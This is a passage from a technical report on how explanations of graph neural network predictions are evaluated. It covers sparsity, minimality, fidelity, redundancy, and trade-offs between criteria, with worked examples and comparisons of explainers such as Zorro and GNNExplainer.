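One alternative is to add up the scores. SMGNN does this during training: according to Tai and colleagues, its objective includes a penalty on the sum of the edge scores divided by the number of edges. Another alternative is entropy, which Funke and colleagues use for the explainer Zorro. They divide each score by the sum of all scores, so that the results add up to 1, and compute

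$$H(p)=-\sum_{f\in M}p(f)\,\log p(f)\qquad\text{with}\qquad p(f)=\frac{\text{mask}(f)}{\sum_{f'\in M}\text{mask}(f')}$$

where M is the set of all the elements that the mask covers. The entropy is highest, at log |M|, when every element has the same score. For a hard mask with k elements it is log k, so $e^{H}$ can be read as an effective number of edges. Funke and colleagues call this quantity sparsity too, although here a lower value means a smaller explanation.

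| Mask on the 20-edge graph | Sum of scores | 1 − sum/20 | Entropy | Effective edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 6 | 0.70 | 1.79 | 6 |
| Motif edges 0.9, others 0.1 | 6.8 | 0.66 | 2.47 | 11.9 |
| Every edge 0.3 | 6 | 0.70 | 3.00 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 3.00 | 20 |

The fourth mask has the same sum as the motif but does not single out any edge, which shows in its entropy. However, the fourth mask and B have the same entropy, because the division removes the overall level of the scores, even though a GNN may respond very differently to a graph with all its messages at 30% strength. A paper that evaluates soft masks should ideally report both the sum and the entropy.

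Most papers avoid the problem by turning the soft mask into a hard one, but the rule they use can fix the sparsity before the explainer has run. The top-25% rule in the GraphXAI tests, for example, gave every explainer a sparsity of about 0.75, so that figure can't be used to judge the explainers. With a fixed threshold, sparsity varies between explainers, but it also depends on the scale of their scores. Halving every score in the third mask leaves the order of the edges unchanged, but with a threshold of 0.5 the explanation shrinks from six edges to none.

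### Small and minimal

An explanation is minimal if we cannot drop anything from it without losing the property that made it an explanation. For a sufficient explanation, that property is preserving the prediction. A is minimal, but B is not. C is smaller than A, but it isn't a candidate because it doesn't preserve the prediction.

A minimal explanation is not always the smallest one. Suppose a GNN gives a positive label to any graph with a complete house or a complete triangle elsewhere, and a graph contains both. The house is a minimal explanation with six edges, but the triangle also explains the label and has only three. An explainer that starts from the whole graph and prunes edges one at a time could end with either.

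Checking that an explanation is minimal takes one run of the GNN per edge if deleting more edges can never restore a lost prediction. This condition does not hold for every model. For example, if a GNN predicts whether the number of red nodes is even, and a graph has two red nodes, deleting either one changes the prediction and deleting both changes it back. A test that deletes one node at a time would classify the pair as minimal, although the empty explanation also yields "even".

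Funke and colleagues construct a similar case. Their classifier adds up the features of four nodes and outputs class 1 if the sum is at least 0. If we set every feature to 0, the sum is 0 and the class is 1, so an empty explanation preserves the prediction. But the prediction changes if, for example, one node has the value −1 and the others have 0. Funke and colleagues therefore require an explanation to hold when the rest of the input is random.

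The natural measure of a counterfactual explanation's size is the number of edits. In the running example, deleting C takes one edit and deleting A takes six. Both deletions flip the prediction, so C is the better counterfactual.

So the sizes of the two kinds of explanation aren't comparable. A counterfactual with one edge and a sufficient explanation with six answer different questions, so the first isn't six times as good. Some counterfactual methods also add edges. For example, a ring of five nodes becomes a house when we add one edge across it, so that edge explains why the GNN did not predict "house". Since the added edge isn't in the original graph, we can't measure the explanation's size as a share of the graph and have to count edits instead.

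### Comparing explainers at the same size

Larger explanations tend to look more sufficient, so fidelity scores can only be compared fairly between explanations of similar size. The usual solution is to cut every explainer's ranking at the same sparsity, but a single cut can miss a difference. For example, if one explainer ranks the six motif edges first, and another ranks five of them first, then four outside edges, then the last motif edge, a cut after five edges leaves only motif edges in both explanations.

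| Sparsity | Edges kept | Fid-, first explainer | Fid-, second explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.60 | 8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The explainers tie at two of these cuts and are as far apart as possible at the third. Researchers therefore often plot the score against sparsity, or average it over a range of sparsity levels. *Explainable Malware Detection through Integrated Graph Reduction and Learning Techniques* (2024) plots such a curve for GNNExplainer. It keeps the top 10% of edges, then the top 20%, and so on up to the full graph, and measures the detector's accuracy on each subgraph. With one of the two node feature types tested, accuracy started from 92% even for small subgraphs. A curve like this is easier to interpret next to one for randomly chosen edges, since some detectors would be accurate on almost any tenth of the graph.

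Li and colleagues object that the same sparsity affects different graphs differently. Removing half of the edges may not affect the prediction for a node with a large neighbourhood but may change it for a node with a small one. For example, at a sparsity of 0.5, an explainer with a perfect ranking keeps 50 edges of a 100-edge graph, including all of the six-edge motif, and its Fid- is 0. In a 10-edge graph it can keep only five edges, so the motif is incomplete and Fid- is 0.7. Average Fid- over such graphs therefore partly reflects their size.

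Their solution is to hold the quality of the explanation fixed and compare the sizes. They define explanation confidence as

$$EC=1-\frac{\left|P(c\mid G)-P(c\mid G_S)\right|}{P(c\mid G)}$$

where c is the predicted class, G the graph and $G_S$ the explanation. For each graph, they find the highest sparsity at which the explanation reaches a confidence of 0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95, and then average these sparsities. The first explainer above reaches every level with six edges, for an average of 0.70. The second needs ten edges and gets 0.50.

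This is a better way to compare explainers on one set of graphs, but graph size still affects the scores. The perfect explainer would now score 0.94 on the 100-edge graph and 0.40 on the 10-edge graph, so averages from different datasets still aren't comparable. Explanation confidence can also be negative, although Li and colleagues claim it always lies between 0 and 1. With three or more classes, the probability might rise from 0.4 on the graph to 0.9 on the explanation, which would give a confidence of −0.25.

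They applied the measure to three explainers on three citation networks. GraphMASK consistently kept the fewest edges at a given confidence. A conventional Fid+ score, averaged over sparsities from 0.5 to 0.95, sometimes ranked a different explainer first. On the Cora network with GAT as the GNN, for example, GNNExplainer scored 0.45 and GraphMASK 0.23. We can't attribute this reversal only to how the two measures treat size, because Fid+ measures necessity and explanation confidence measures sufficiency.

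### Why necessity scores miss irrelevant edges

Azzolin and colleagues proved that the common necessity scores do not get worse as an explanation fills up with irrelevant edges, so size needs a separate measure. A graph whose nodes form a line shows why.

Suppose we want to explain the label that a one-layer GNN gives to the first of 11 nodes in a row, where messages pass along the line towards that node. One layer carries messages one step, so only the edge from the second node matters. Suppose also that deleting this edge lowers the predicted probability by 0.7 and flips the label. A good explanation consists of this edge alone, and including all 10 edges would make it a bad one.

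| Score | The relevant edge | All 10 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Fid+ (delete the whole explanation) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Probability of necessity | 1 | 1 |
| Robust Fid+ (delete each edge with probability 0.3) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Delete exactly one edge at random | 0.7 | 0.07 |

For Fid+ and the probability of necessity, both deletions cut the first node off from its only source of messages, so the GNN computes the same output after either one. Robust Fid+ deletes each edge independently, so the relevant edge is deleted 30% of the time, however many other edges the explanation contains.

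The general proof follows the same lines. Let an explanation contain r relevant edges and any number of irrelevant ones, where irrelevant means that deleting them never affects the output. The output then depends only on which relevant edges are gone. If we delete the whole explanation, all r are gone. If we delete each edge with probability κ, a particular set of j relevant edges is the set that disappears with probability

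$$\kappa^{j}(1-\kappa)^{r-j}$$

The number of irrelevant edges does not appear in this expression, so it cannot affect the score.

The last row of the table suggests the remedy, which is to delete a fixed number of edges, b, from the explanation. If the explanation has s edges, the chance of hitting at least one of the r relevant ones is

$$1-\binom{s-r}{b}\Big/\binom{s}{b}$$

and this falls as irrelevant edges increase s. With b = 1, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so this score, like F-Fidelity, can tell the motif from the whole graph. C also gets 0.7, because the change does nothing to test sufficiency.

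The benefit disappears if b is a fixed share of the explanation, because larger explanations then lose more edges. If b is a share of the graph, the score depends on how many edges lie outside the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues give the example of an explanation with two edges, only one of them relevant, and a budget of 10% of the graph. In a 10-edge graph, the test deletes one edge of the explanation, which is the relevant one half the time. In a 20-edge graph, it deletes both, so it always removes the relevant one. F-Fidelity's limit on deletions is also a share of the graph and has the same weakness. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set b as a share of the average graph size in the dataset, which makes it the same for every graph.

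They tested this on GSAT's explanations for the Motif2 dataset. They kept either the top 30% or the top 90% of edges and averaged the scores over five training runs, on a scale where higher is better:

| Score | Top 30% of edges | Top 90% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Fid+ | 18 ± 2 | 21 ± 2 |
| Necessity with a fixed budget | 54 ± 4 | 34 ± 2 |

Tripling the size of the explanation raised robust Fid+ only slightly but lowered the fixed-budget score by 20 points. The rise is consistent with the proof, since the larger explanations may include relevant edges that the smaller ones missed.

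The gap between 54 and 34 partly reflects the budget, which was 30% of the average graph. In a graph of average size, that is enough to delete the entire top-30% explanation but only a third of the top-90% one. A smaller budget might give a smaller gap. It is also unclear how the test should handle an explanation with fewer than b edges, such as C when b is 2.

### Redundant edges and disagreement between runs

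Superfluous edges also make explanations less stable. Self-explainable GNNs trained on the same data with different random seeds often give different explanations. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong et al., 2025) traces this to redundancy, which it attributes to training objectives that constrain the size of explanations too weakly. Redundancy here means unnecessary parts of an explanation, not the redundant evidence in a graph with two houses.

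The running example shows how this could happen. Suppose training allows ten edges in the explanation. The six motif edges are enough for the prediction, so each run chooses the other four more or less at random from the 14 outside edges. Two runs then agree on the motif, but on average about 5.7 edges appear in only one of the two explanations. Every explanation is sufficient, so a test of sufficiency would not reveal the problem.

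Designs differ in whether and how they limit explanation size. Tai and colleagues, in their later work on self-inconsistency, note that GAT trains on classification loss with no penalty on size. SMGNN penalises the sum of the scores. GSAT penalises scores for departing from a preset probability. If that probability is 0.5, nothing pushes an irrelevant edge's score much below 0.5, so we expect GSAT's masks to retain a good deal of redundancy.

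Strengthening the penalty helps only up to a point, since the strongest penalty reduced accuracy on BA-2Motifs. The same penalty applies to every graph, and when the total allowed score is too low, the motif edges' scores fall too. For example, if the scores in a house graph can add up to at most 4, its six motif edges can average at most 0.67, even if every other edge gets 0.

The 2025 paper concludes that redundancy is hard to eliminate and recommends combining several models instead. In the example with four spare places, the motif edges appear in every run, while each outside edge appears in 29% of runs, so averaging a few runs would clearly separate the two groups. The drawback is having to train all those models.

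Another approach takes less computation because it works on a single model. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) link redundancy to self-inconsistency, since the scores that change on a second pass belong mostly to unimportant features. They therefore train a model as usual, freeze its encoder (the part that computes the nodes' internal numbers), and fine-tune the rest with a penalty on the difference between the first and second explanations. In a case study with five independently trained models, the explanations became more alike and closer to the human annotations. This supports the link, but the penalty targets only inconsistency, so a model could satisfy it by marking the same superfluous edges twice.

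### Whether people understand smaller explanations better

The main reason to want compact explanations is that people are supposed to understand them better. Dai and colleagues report the view that explanations should be compact, sparse and free of redundancy. Funke and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that people find hard masks easier to interpret than soft ones. Neither claim is enough to determine how small a graph explanation should be.

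It is hard to find user studies that vary the size of a graph explanation and measure how well people understand it. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022) reports a user study, but it concerns explanations of forecasting errors, not graphs. Li and colleagues point out that graph data, unlike images and text, is hard to visualise and hard even for experts to understand, which may partly explain why such studies are hard to find.

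Smaller explanations may not always be clearer. *GraphXAIN* (2024), which adds written narratives to GNN explanations, shows examples in which GNNExplainer had to return the seven most influential nodes. Some of the resulting subgraphs were disconnected, which made them look unintuitive. The explanation for one node needed at least 14 nodes to be connected, and that made it harder to take in. The seven scattered nodes score better on sparsity, but a reader might still prefer the 14 connected ones. These examples were chosen to show why a narrative helps, so they cannot settle the question. A direct test would show people explanations of different sizes for the same prediction and ask them what the GNN would predict after a given edge is removed.

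## Where the criteria conflict

The criteria are less compatible than they look in the running example. The motif there does well on all of them because it is sufficient, necessary and fairly small. With a slightly different graph or model, an explanation may improve on one criterion only by getting worse on another.

### Sufficiency against necessity

Return to the graph with two separate houses, for which the GNN gives "house" a probability of 0.9 if at least one house is complete and 0.2 otherwise. If the graph has 40 edges, 28 of them irrelevant, we can compare several explanations of the same prediction:

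| Explanation | Edges | Fid- | Fid+ | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One house | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Both houses | 12 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| One house and one edge of the other | 7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.825 |
| One edge from each house | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.95 |

The argument for treating a single house as the explanation is that an explanation should be enough to produce the prediction and should contain nothing superfluous. A single house meets both conditions.

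A Fid+ of 0 does not make the first house irrelevant. The score is 0 because the second house is enough to preserve the prediction when we delete the first, just as a room lit by two lamps stays light when one of them fails.

Marking both houses answers the objection, and most people would probably call it the full explanation. By these three scores, however, it is worse than marking one house plus one edge of the other, which is just as sufficient, just as necessary and five edges smaller, although it looks like a mistake. The smaller explanation scores as well on necessity because Fid+ deletes the whole explanation at once, and losing one edge is enough to break the second house. If we delete only two random edges of the explanation, the average drop is 0.38 when both houses are marked and 0.20 for the smaller explanation, so the fuller explanation scores higher, as one would expect.

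This prediction has no correct explanation under the strict definition of faithfulness. A strictly sufficient explanation must contain a complete house. Deleting one edge of that house leaves the other house intact, so the output does not change, and the explanation is not strictly necessary.

This kind of redundancy is common. Funke and colleagues searched for non-overlapping explanations of each prediction and found between two and ten for about half of the 300 nodes they studied. Two of these explanations can involve the same nodes if they use different features, so they are not always as separate as the two houses in the example.

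Some theoretical work avoids the problem by assumption. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) includes the condition that if a larger graph contains the explanation of a smaller one, both graphs have the same explanation. Applying this condition to the two graphs that each have only one of the houses gives the two-house graph two different explanations, which is a contradiction. The correct description is "this house or that one", which a single subgraph cannot express.

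### Compactness against faithfulness

The smallest subgraph that preserves a prediction can have a faithfulness of zero. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, prove this for what they call trivial explanations. A subgraph R is a trivial explanation of the label g(G) if

$$g(R)=g(G)\quad\text{and}\quad g(R')\neq g(G)\ \text{ for every } R'\subseteq G \text{ with } |R'|<|R|$$

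They compare it with a prime implicant explanation, a notion from logic. A prime implicant explanation must satisfy

$$g(R')=g(G)\quad\text{for every } R' \text{ with } R\subseteq R'\subseteq G$$

and no smaller part of it may satisfy the same condition. A trivial explanation only has to work on its own, while a prime implicant explanation has to work with any part of the complement added back. EST, the test from the benchmark of false explanations, samples from the same set of graphs.

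A classifier that checks whether a graph has at least one edge outputs "yes" for a triangle. Any single edge is a trivial explanation of that output. It is perfectly sufficient, because adding edges cannot change the output. But deleting it leaves two other edges and the same output, so its necessity is 0. Its faithfulness, the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, is therefore 0.

Trivial explanations can also fail to show which rule a model follows. Another classifier might check whether every node has at least one edge. It also outputs "yes" for the triangle, and a single edge with its two end nodes is again enough to produce that output. The two classifiers have the same trivial explanations on every graph where they agree. Prime implicant explanations distinguish them. For the classifier that checks every node, the explanation must include two edges of the triangle, because with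 only one edge the third node is isolated when we add it back.

Explanations of "no" answers can be just as uninformative. If a graph has three nodes and only two of them share an edge, the classifier that checks every node answers "no". A user would expect the isolated node as the explanation, but any of the three nodes, taken alone, is an equally good trivial explanation.

This matters because common training objectives aim for trivial explanations. Azzolin and co-authors show that for a self-explainable GNN with perfect accuracy and hard masks, the objectives of GISST, GSAT, LRI and GMT are at their minimum exactly when every explanation is trivial. (As the benchmark of false explanations showed, pressure for small size can also favour degenerate explanations.)

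One defence of small explanations is that most benchmarks are about motifs. If a rule only requires that some pattern exists, and the pattern is present, every trivial explanation is also a prime implicant explanation, so it is minimal and remains sufficient whatever is deleted from the rest of the graph.

However, this does not make it faithful. Azzolin and colleagues also prove that an explanation has non-zero necessity only if it overlaps every prime implicant explanation of the prediction. In the two-house graph, each house is a prime implicant explanation and the two share no edges, so marking only one gives a faithfulness of 0.

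The other kinds of explanation can be large and take a lot of computation. For the question "is there at least one edge?", only an explanation that contains every edge has non-zero necessity. For the question about isolated nodes, a prime implicant explanation has to touch every node, which takes at least 50 edges in a graph of 100 nodes. Finding or checking such explanations can also require running the model on every possible subgraph.

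Azzolin and colleagues respond by no longer requiring every part of an explanation to be a subgraph. Their Dual-Channel GNN combines a self-explainable GNN with a linear model that takes only the sum of the node features as input, and a small network learns how much to use each channel. When the task was to decide whether a graph had more red or blue nodes, the model used only the linear channel and reached 100% accuracy. Readers can see the rule directly in the linear channel's weights, whereas no small subgraph could show it. When the label depended on both a cycle and the number of red nodes, the model used both channels, and removing either one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 50% and 60%.

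This is a promising way to resolve the conflict when the non-structural part of a task is simple. It does not help with two houses, where the evidence is structural and redundant. The extra channel also did not always help on unfamiliar graphs. In one test, it reduced SMGNN's accuracy from 62% to 43%.

### Faithfulness against informativeness

If we require perfect faithfulness and ignore size, the resulting explanation contains no information about the model for a large class of GNNs. Azzolin and colleagues prove this in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*.

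The theorem concerns injective GNNs. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Averaging messages is not injective, because a node that receives one message of 3 and a node that receives two messages of 3 both end up with 3. Adding the messages gives 3 and 6 instead. In an injective GNN, every change to the features or edges that feed into a prediction changes the output, even if only slightly.

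The theorem covers tasks with two classes and tests that only remove things. Under these conditions, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's label is the whole graph. For a node's label, it is the whole neighbourhood within reach of the GNN's layers, provided that messages travel only along edges. The proof for graphs is short:

1. Suppose that an explanation leaves out an edge.
2. Delete that edge. It belongs to the complement, so a strictly sufficient explanation would keep the output exactly the same.
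3. The GNN is injective, so the output changes, and the explanation is not strictly sufficient.
4. The whole graph has no complement, so it is strictly sufficient. Every deletion from it changes the output, so it is also strictly necessary.

This argument does not depend on the trained weights, so two injective GNNs trained on the same graphs with opposite labels would have identical strictly faithful explanations. A GNN must be injective to match the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a standard procedure for telling graphs apart, so Azzolin and colleagues describe a trade-off between explainability and expressive power.

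One objection is that users don't need strict faithfulness, and Azzolin and colleagues concede in a footnote that one can aim for explanations that are faithful enough and smaller than the whole graph. In the running example, suppose that each of the 14 edges outside the motif raises the probability of "house" by 0.0001. The motif is no longer strictly faithful, but its Fid- is only 0.0014, and few users would care. The theorem also applies to changes in probability, not in the predicted class, and effects this small would rarely change the class.

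So the theorem rules out only perfect faithfulness as a goal. We still have to decide how much faithfulness is enough. The motif is an acceptable explanation with a tolerance of 0.01, but with a tolerance of 0.001 we would have to add four edges that look irrelevant.

The theorem does not always apply to self-explainable GNNs, because their classifier receives only the selected subgraph. Suppose that the classifier is injective and that the extractor selects the same subgraph however the rest of the graph changes. The explanation is then strictly sufficient, because those changes do not affect the output. It is also strictly necessary, because deleting part of it changes the classifier's input and therefore its output. A small explanation can be strictly faithful in this case because the complete model ignores everything outside the selection and so is not injective.

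In practice, information from the complement often leaks into the classifier. Azzolin and colleagues list four ways to prevent this:

- The extractor gives edges outside the explanation a score of exactly 0.
- The classifier starts from the raw node features, because the extractor's internal numbers already contain messages from the whole graph.
- The readout covers only the explanation.
- Messages travel only along edges, without shortcuts between distant nodes.

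None of the popular designs examined did all four, and adding the missing ones had mixed results. Hard scores raised the RAGE model's faithfulness from 33 to 46 out of 100 on a set of molecules, but reduced GSAT's accuracy on Motif2 from 92% to 53%, apparently because exact zeros make training difficult.

Even a classifier without leaks is not enough if the extractor changes its selection, as it does in the model that marks a green or violet node. The two-house graph creates a different problem, because deleting an edge from the selected house may lead the extractor to select the other house, which looks the same to the classifier. The output then stays the same, so the explanation was not strictly necessary. This way of avoiding the conflict therefore works only when the graph contains no equally good substitute for the explanation.

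### Robustness against faithfulness

A small change to the graph can alter the reasons for a prediction without altering the prediction itself. A faithful explanation then has to change too, which lowers its stability score.

For example, suppose a graph contains a house motif and a separate triangle motif, and one node has a feature with the value 0.51. The GNN relies on the house if this value is above 0.5 and on the triangle otherwise. It outputs 0.9 as long as the motif it relies on is complete. Lowering the feature to 0.49 leaves the output at 0.9, but the GNN now relies on the triangle instead of the house.

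| Explainer | Marks at 0.51 | Marks at 0.49 | Cosine distance | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the GNN | house | triangle | 1 | both times |
| Always marks the house | house | house | 0 | only at 0.51 |
| Always marks both | house and triangle | house and triangle | 0 | sufficient, but with superfluous edges |

The explainer that is right both times gets the worst possible stability score. Marking both motifs is stable and sufficient, but the explanation then has nine edges, and the GNN relies on only six or three of them. Here an explainer can be stable only by being less faithful or less compact.

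Robustness and faithfulness may also support each other. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that requiring explanations of AI models to be robust should help uncover faithful ones, although it acknowledges that the stability of explanations could vary a lot with the measure of faithfulness. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes the connection more precise. It defines infidelity as the error in using an explanation's scores to predict how the model's output will change. It then proves that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model to slight changes in the input, the worst infidelity among the changed inputs is at least the difference between the two sensitivities.

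This suggests that an explainer should be no more sensitive than the model. When GNNExplainer's runs give different explanations for the same graph, all of the instability comes from the explainer, so reducing it could also improve faithfulness. When the other explainer switches from the house to the triangle, its explanation changes completely, but so does the GNN's response to deletions. Smoothing away that change would make the explanation wrong. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites evidence from outside graph learning that smoothing gradient-based explanations made them less faithful.

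Testing each explanation for faithfulness on its own graph can distinguish these two cases, much as it can when runs disagree.

### Zorro and RDT-fidelity

Zorro, an explainer by Funke and colleagues, was an early attempt to satisfy several criteria at once. It looks for explanations that are valid, sparse and stable. An explanation is valid if the GNN still predicts the same class when we set the rest of the input to 0. It is stable if the prediction also stays the same when we fill in the rest at random.

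Zorro explains node classifications by selecting a set S of nodes and features. Its central measure, RDT-fidelity, is named after rate-distortion theory, which studies how far a message can be compressed before the receiver can no longer reconstruct it well enough. The formula is

$$\mathcal{F}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{Z}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(Y_S)=\Phi(X)\big]\Big]\qquad Y_S=X\odot M+Z\odot(1-M)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the predicted class, $X$ the original features and $M$ a mask that is 1 for the selected features of the selected nodes. $Z$ contains random values, each drawn from the same feature's values elsewhere in the dataset. If the prediction stays the same for 85 of 100 random draws of $Z$, the estimated RDT-fidelity is 0.85.

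Finding the smallest explanation with a given RDT-fidelity is too hard to do exactly, so Zorro builds one greedily:

1. Rank each node by its RDT-fidelity when all features are available, and each feature by its RDT-fidelity when all nodes are available.
2. Start the explanation with the best node or feature.
3. Try adding each of the 10 highest-ranked remaining nodes and features, and keep the one that gives the highest RDT-fidelity.
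4. Repeat until the explanation reaches a threshold τ, such as 0.85 or 0.98.

The table shows the averages for a GCN on the Cora citation network. The sizes are effective numbers calculated from each mask's entropy.

| Explainer | Effective features | Effective nodes | RDT-fidelity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | about 1,430 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| PGM-Explainer | no feature mask | 8 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
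| Plain gradients | 59 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Empty explanation | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Zorro, τ = 0.85 | 7 | 4 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Zorro, τ = 0.98 | 15 | 5 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Zorro's explanations are both smaller and more sufficient than the others. GNNExplainer's feature mask gives almost equal weight to all 1,433 features, so it barely singles out any of them. In a separate test, a GCN retrained on the 10 features that Zorro (τ = 0.98) marked most often reached 72% accuracy, compared with 79% for all 1,433. However, Zorro is slower. On a synthetic dataset, it took 7 to 15 seconds per node, while GNNExplainer took 0.3 seconds.

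Zorro searches directly for high RDT-fidelity, so its lead on that measure is expected. Some of the lead also depends on how soft masks are treated. When Funke and colleagues kept the top half of the gradient scores as a hard mask, the RDT-fidelity of plain gradients rose from 0.15 to 0.89, slightly above Zorro's 0.87 at the lower threshold. That explanation used about 700 features, compared with Zorro's seven, so Zorro still offers the better combination of fidelity and compactness, but plain gradients are not nearly as bad as the table suggests.

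Zorro also satisfies fewer criteria than its three aims suggest. Its stability score depends only on the RDT-fidelity p:

$$\text{stability}=\frac{1}{1+p(1-p)}$$

The score is 0.98 for p = 0.98 but a perfect 1 for p = 0, when the explanation never preserves the prediction. It measures how consistently the explanation preserves the prediction, not whether the explainer gives similar answers on similar graphs. Validity and stability therefore both concern sufficiency, and Zorro does not test necessity or robustness in the earlier section's sense.

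Another limitation is that RDT-fidelity can only be informative where node features matter, because the random filling changes features but leaves every edge in place. On BA-2Motifs, where all features are 1, every random value is also 1, so the filling changes nothing and even an empty explanation has an RDT-fidelity of 1.

Within these limits, size and sufficiency still conflict, and τ determines the compromise. On Cora, raising τ from 0.50 to 0.96 enlarged the explanation from about two nodes and three features to about five nodes and 13 features. However, Zorro handles redundant evidence well. A variant continues searching after it finds an explanation, without reusing the same parts of the input, and returns a list of alternatives. Funke and colleagues used this variant to find the nodes with several explanations.

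### Combined scores

When the criteria are combined into a single score, their weights can determine which explainer ranks first. Someone who has to choose one explainer from a list may still prefer a single score, and a harmonic mean such as the characterization score prevents an explanation from getting a high combined score through necessity or sufficiency alone.

The two-house graph shows how easily this happens. Let the combined score be a weighted sum of necessity (Fid+), sufficiency (1 − Fid-) and sparsity:

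| Explanation | Weights 0, 0.5, 0.5 | Equal weights | Weights 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One house | **0.93** | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Both houses | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| One house and one edge of the other | 0.91 | **0.84** | 0.82 |
| One edge from each house | 0.63 | 0.65 | **0.84** |

Each set of weights produces a different winner. The explanation containing both houses cannot win under any weights, because the lopsided explanation does at least as well on every score, and averaging the scores does not correct a flaw they share.

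One defence of combined scores is that different users need different weights. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues similarly that, for explanations in general, the right balance between properties depends on the task. This is a good argument for letting users set the weights, but it does not justify a benchmark that uses one fixed set of weights to choose the best explainer for everybody.

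Qiu, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Graph Inference with Skyline Explanations*, avoid weighting the measures. One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Their method looks for explanations that no other explanation dominates, and returns a limited number of them. In their example, a GNN labels a Bitcoin address "illicit". Explanations optimised for one measure, or for a fixed combination of measures, mostly matched a single money-laundering pattern. The three skyline explanations matched two different patterns and a mixture of both.

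For the two-house graph, a skyline would include the single house and the lopsided explanation, but not both houses, because the lopsided explanation dominates them. Qiu and colleagues also require explanations to be connected, which adds linking edges but does not change this result. A skyline removes the need for weights, but its quality still depends on the measures used. Their paper defines conciseness as the share of edges left out, yet lists lower values as better, which taken literally would favour the whole graph. Qiu and colleagues still used a single number, the Integrated Preference score, to compare their method with CF².

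Another option is to set a minimum for one criterion and optimise another. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes this approach for faithfulness and complexity, and Zorro uses it with the threshold τ. In the two-house graph, the smallest explanation with a Fid- of 0 is a single house. If we also require a Fid+ of at least 0.7, the smallest is the lopsided explanation. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, but a requirement such as "the prediction must stay the same in 98% of random fillings" is easier to understand and dispute than a weight of 0.3.

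## What surveys and comparative studies report about the scores

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: A Taxonomic Survey* that the field had no standard benchmark for GNN explanations. Li, Wang and Yan (2025) surveyed the field again in *Can Graph Neural Networks be Adequately Explained?* and still found no complete set of evaluation criteria. Between these surveys, several teams compared explainers on a large scale, and their results show how much a ranking depends on the data, the GNN and the score.

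### The criteria in the surveys

Li, Wang and Yan group the criteria under correctness, robustness, usability, understandability and computational complexity. In *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations*, Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues (2024) discuss 19 metrics for counterfactual explanations alone. The table matches the surveys' terms with the closest criteria in this report.

| Survey | Terms | Closest criteria here |
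|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | correctness, completeness, plausibility | faithfulness, sufficiency, plausibility |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | explanation accuracy | sufficiency |
| Li, Yang and colleagues | explanation confidence, sparsity | sufficiency, compactness |
| Kakkad and colleagues | factual and counterfactual explanations | sufficiency, necessity |
| Prado-Romero and colleagues | 19 metrics | quality of counterfactuals |
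| Li, Wang and Yan | correctness, robustness, understandability | correctness, robustness, compactness |

The three main criteria do not cover usability or computational complexity, although the computation an explainer requires often determines whether people can use it. Compactness also corresponds only loosely to understandability, since a small explanation can still be hard to understand.

The surveys are more helpful for sorting out terms than for deciding which scores to trust. Dai and colleagues warn that correctness must be balanced with completeness, because a correct explanation can leave out too much detail. They also point out that edges are hard to score because one edge can carry messages in several layers. Li, Yang and colleagues criticise comparisons at a fixed sparsity. As well as reviewing 14 methods, Prado-Romero and colleagues tested most of them using a shared software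 library, GRETEL.

### What researchers test in practice

*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, which introduced an evaluation framework called AIM in 2026, lists the criteria that 19 earlier papers used. Counting the entries gives these totals:

| Criterion | Papers, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 16 |
| Agreement with ground truth | 11 |
| Sparsity | 10 |
| Necessity | 7 |
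| Robustness to changes in the graph | 3 |
| Consistency | 2 |

According to the list, only two of the 16 papers that measured sufficiency, those on Zorro and robust fidelity, took out-of-distribution graphs into account. Of the seven papers that measured necessity, only the one on robust fidelity did.

The numbers make the split between sufficiency and necessity look more certain than it is. The AIM paper describes Fid+ as a measure of sufficiency, but most authors use it for necessity. The paper also credits CF-GNNExplainer with a test of sufficiency, although that method looks for changes that flip the prediction. This confusion does not affect the low counts for robustness and consistency.

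### Twelve explainers on eight kinds of GNN

Most early comparisons used a single GNN architecture. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022; revised version in *ACM Computing Surveys*, 2025), Longa, Azzolin and colleagues tested 12 explainers on eight architectures and six datasets. They analysed only GNNs that reached about 95% accuracy in training, and explained only graphs or nodes that the GNN had classified correctly.

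Their plausibility score is the node-level ROC-AUC against the ground truth. For graph classification, they cut each soft mask at 99 thresholds, average Fid+ and Fid- over the resulting subgraphs, and take the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid-. For a hard mask, this harmonic mean is the characterization score with equal weights.

They also rescale every mask to between 0 and 1, which makes explainers comparable but hides how weakly some of them distinguish the motif from the rest of the graph.

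The table shows which explainer ranked highest on average across the architectures for each graph classification dataset. RG-Explainer generates explanation subgraphs.

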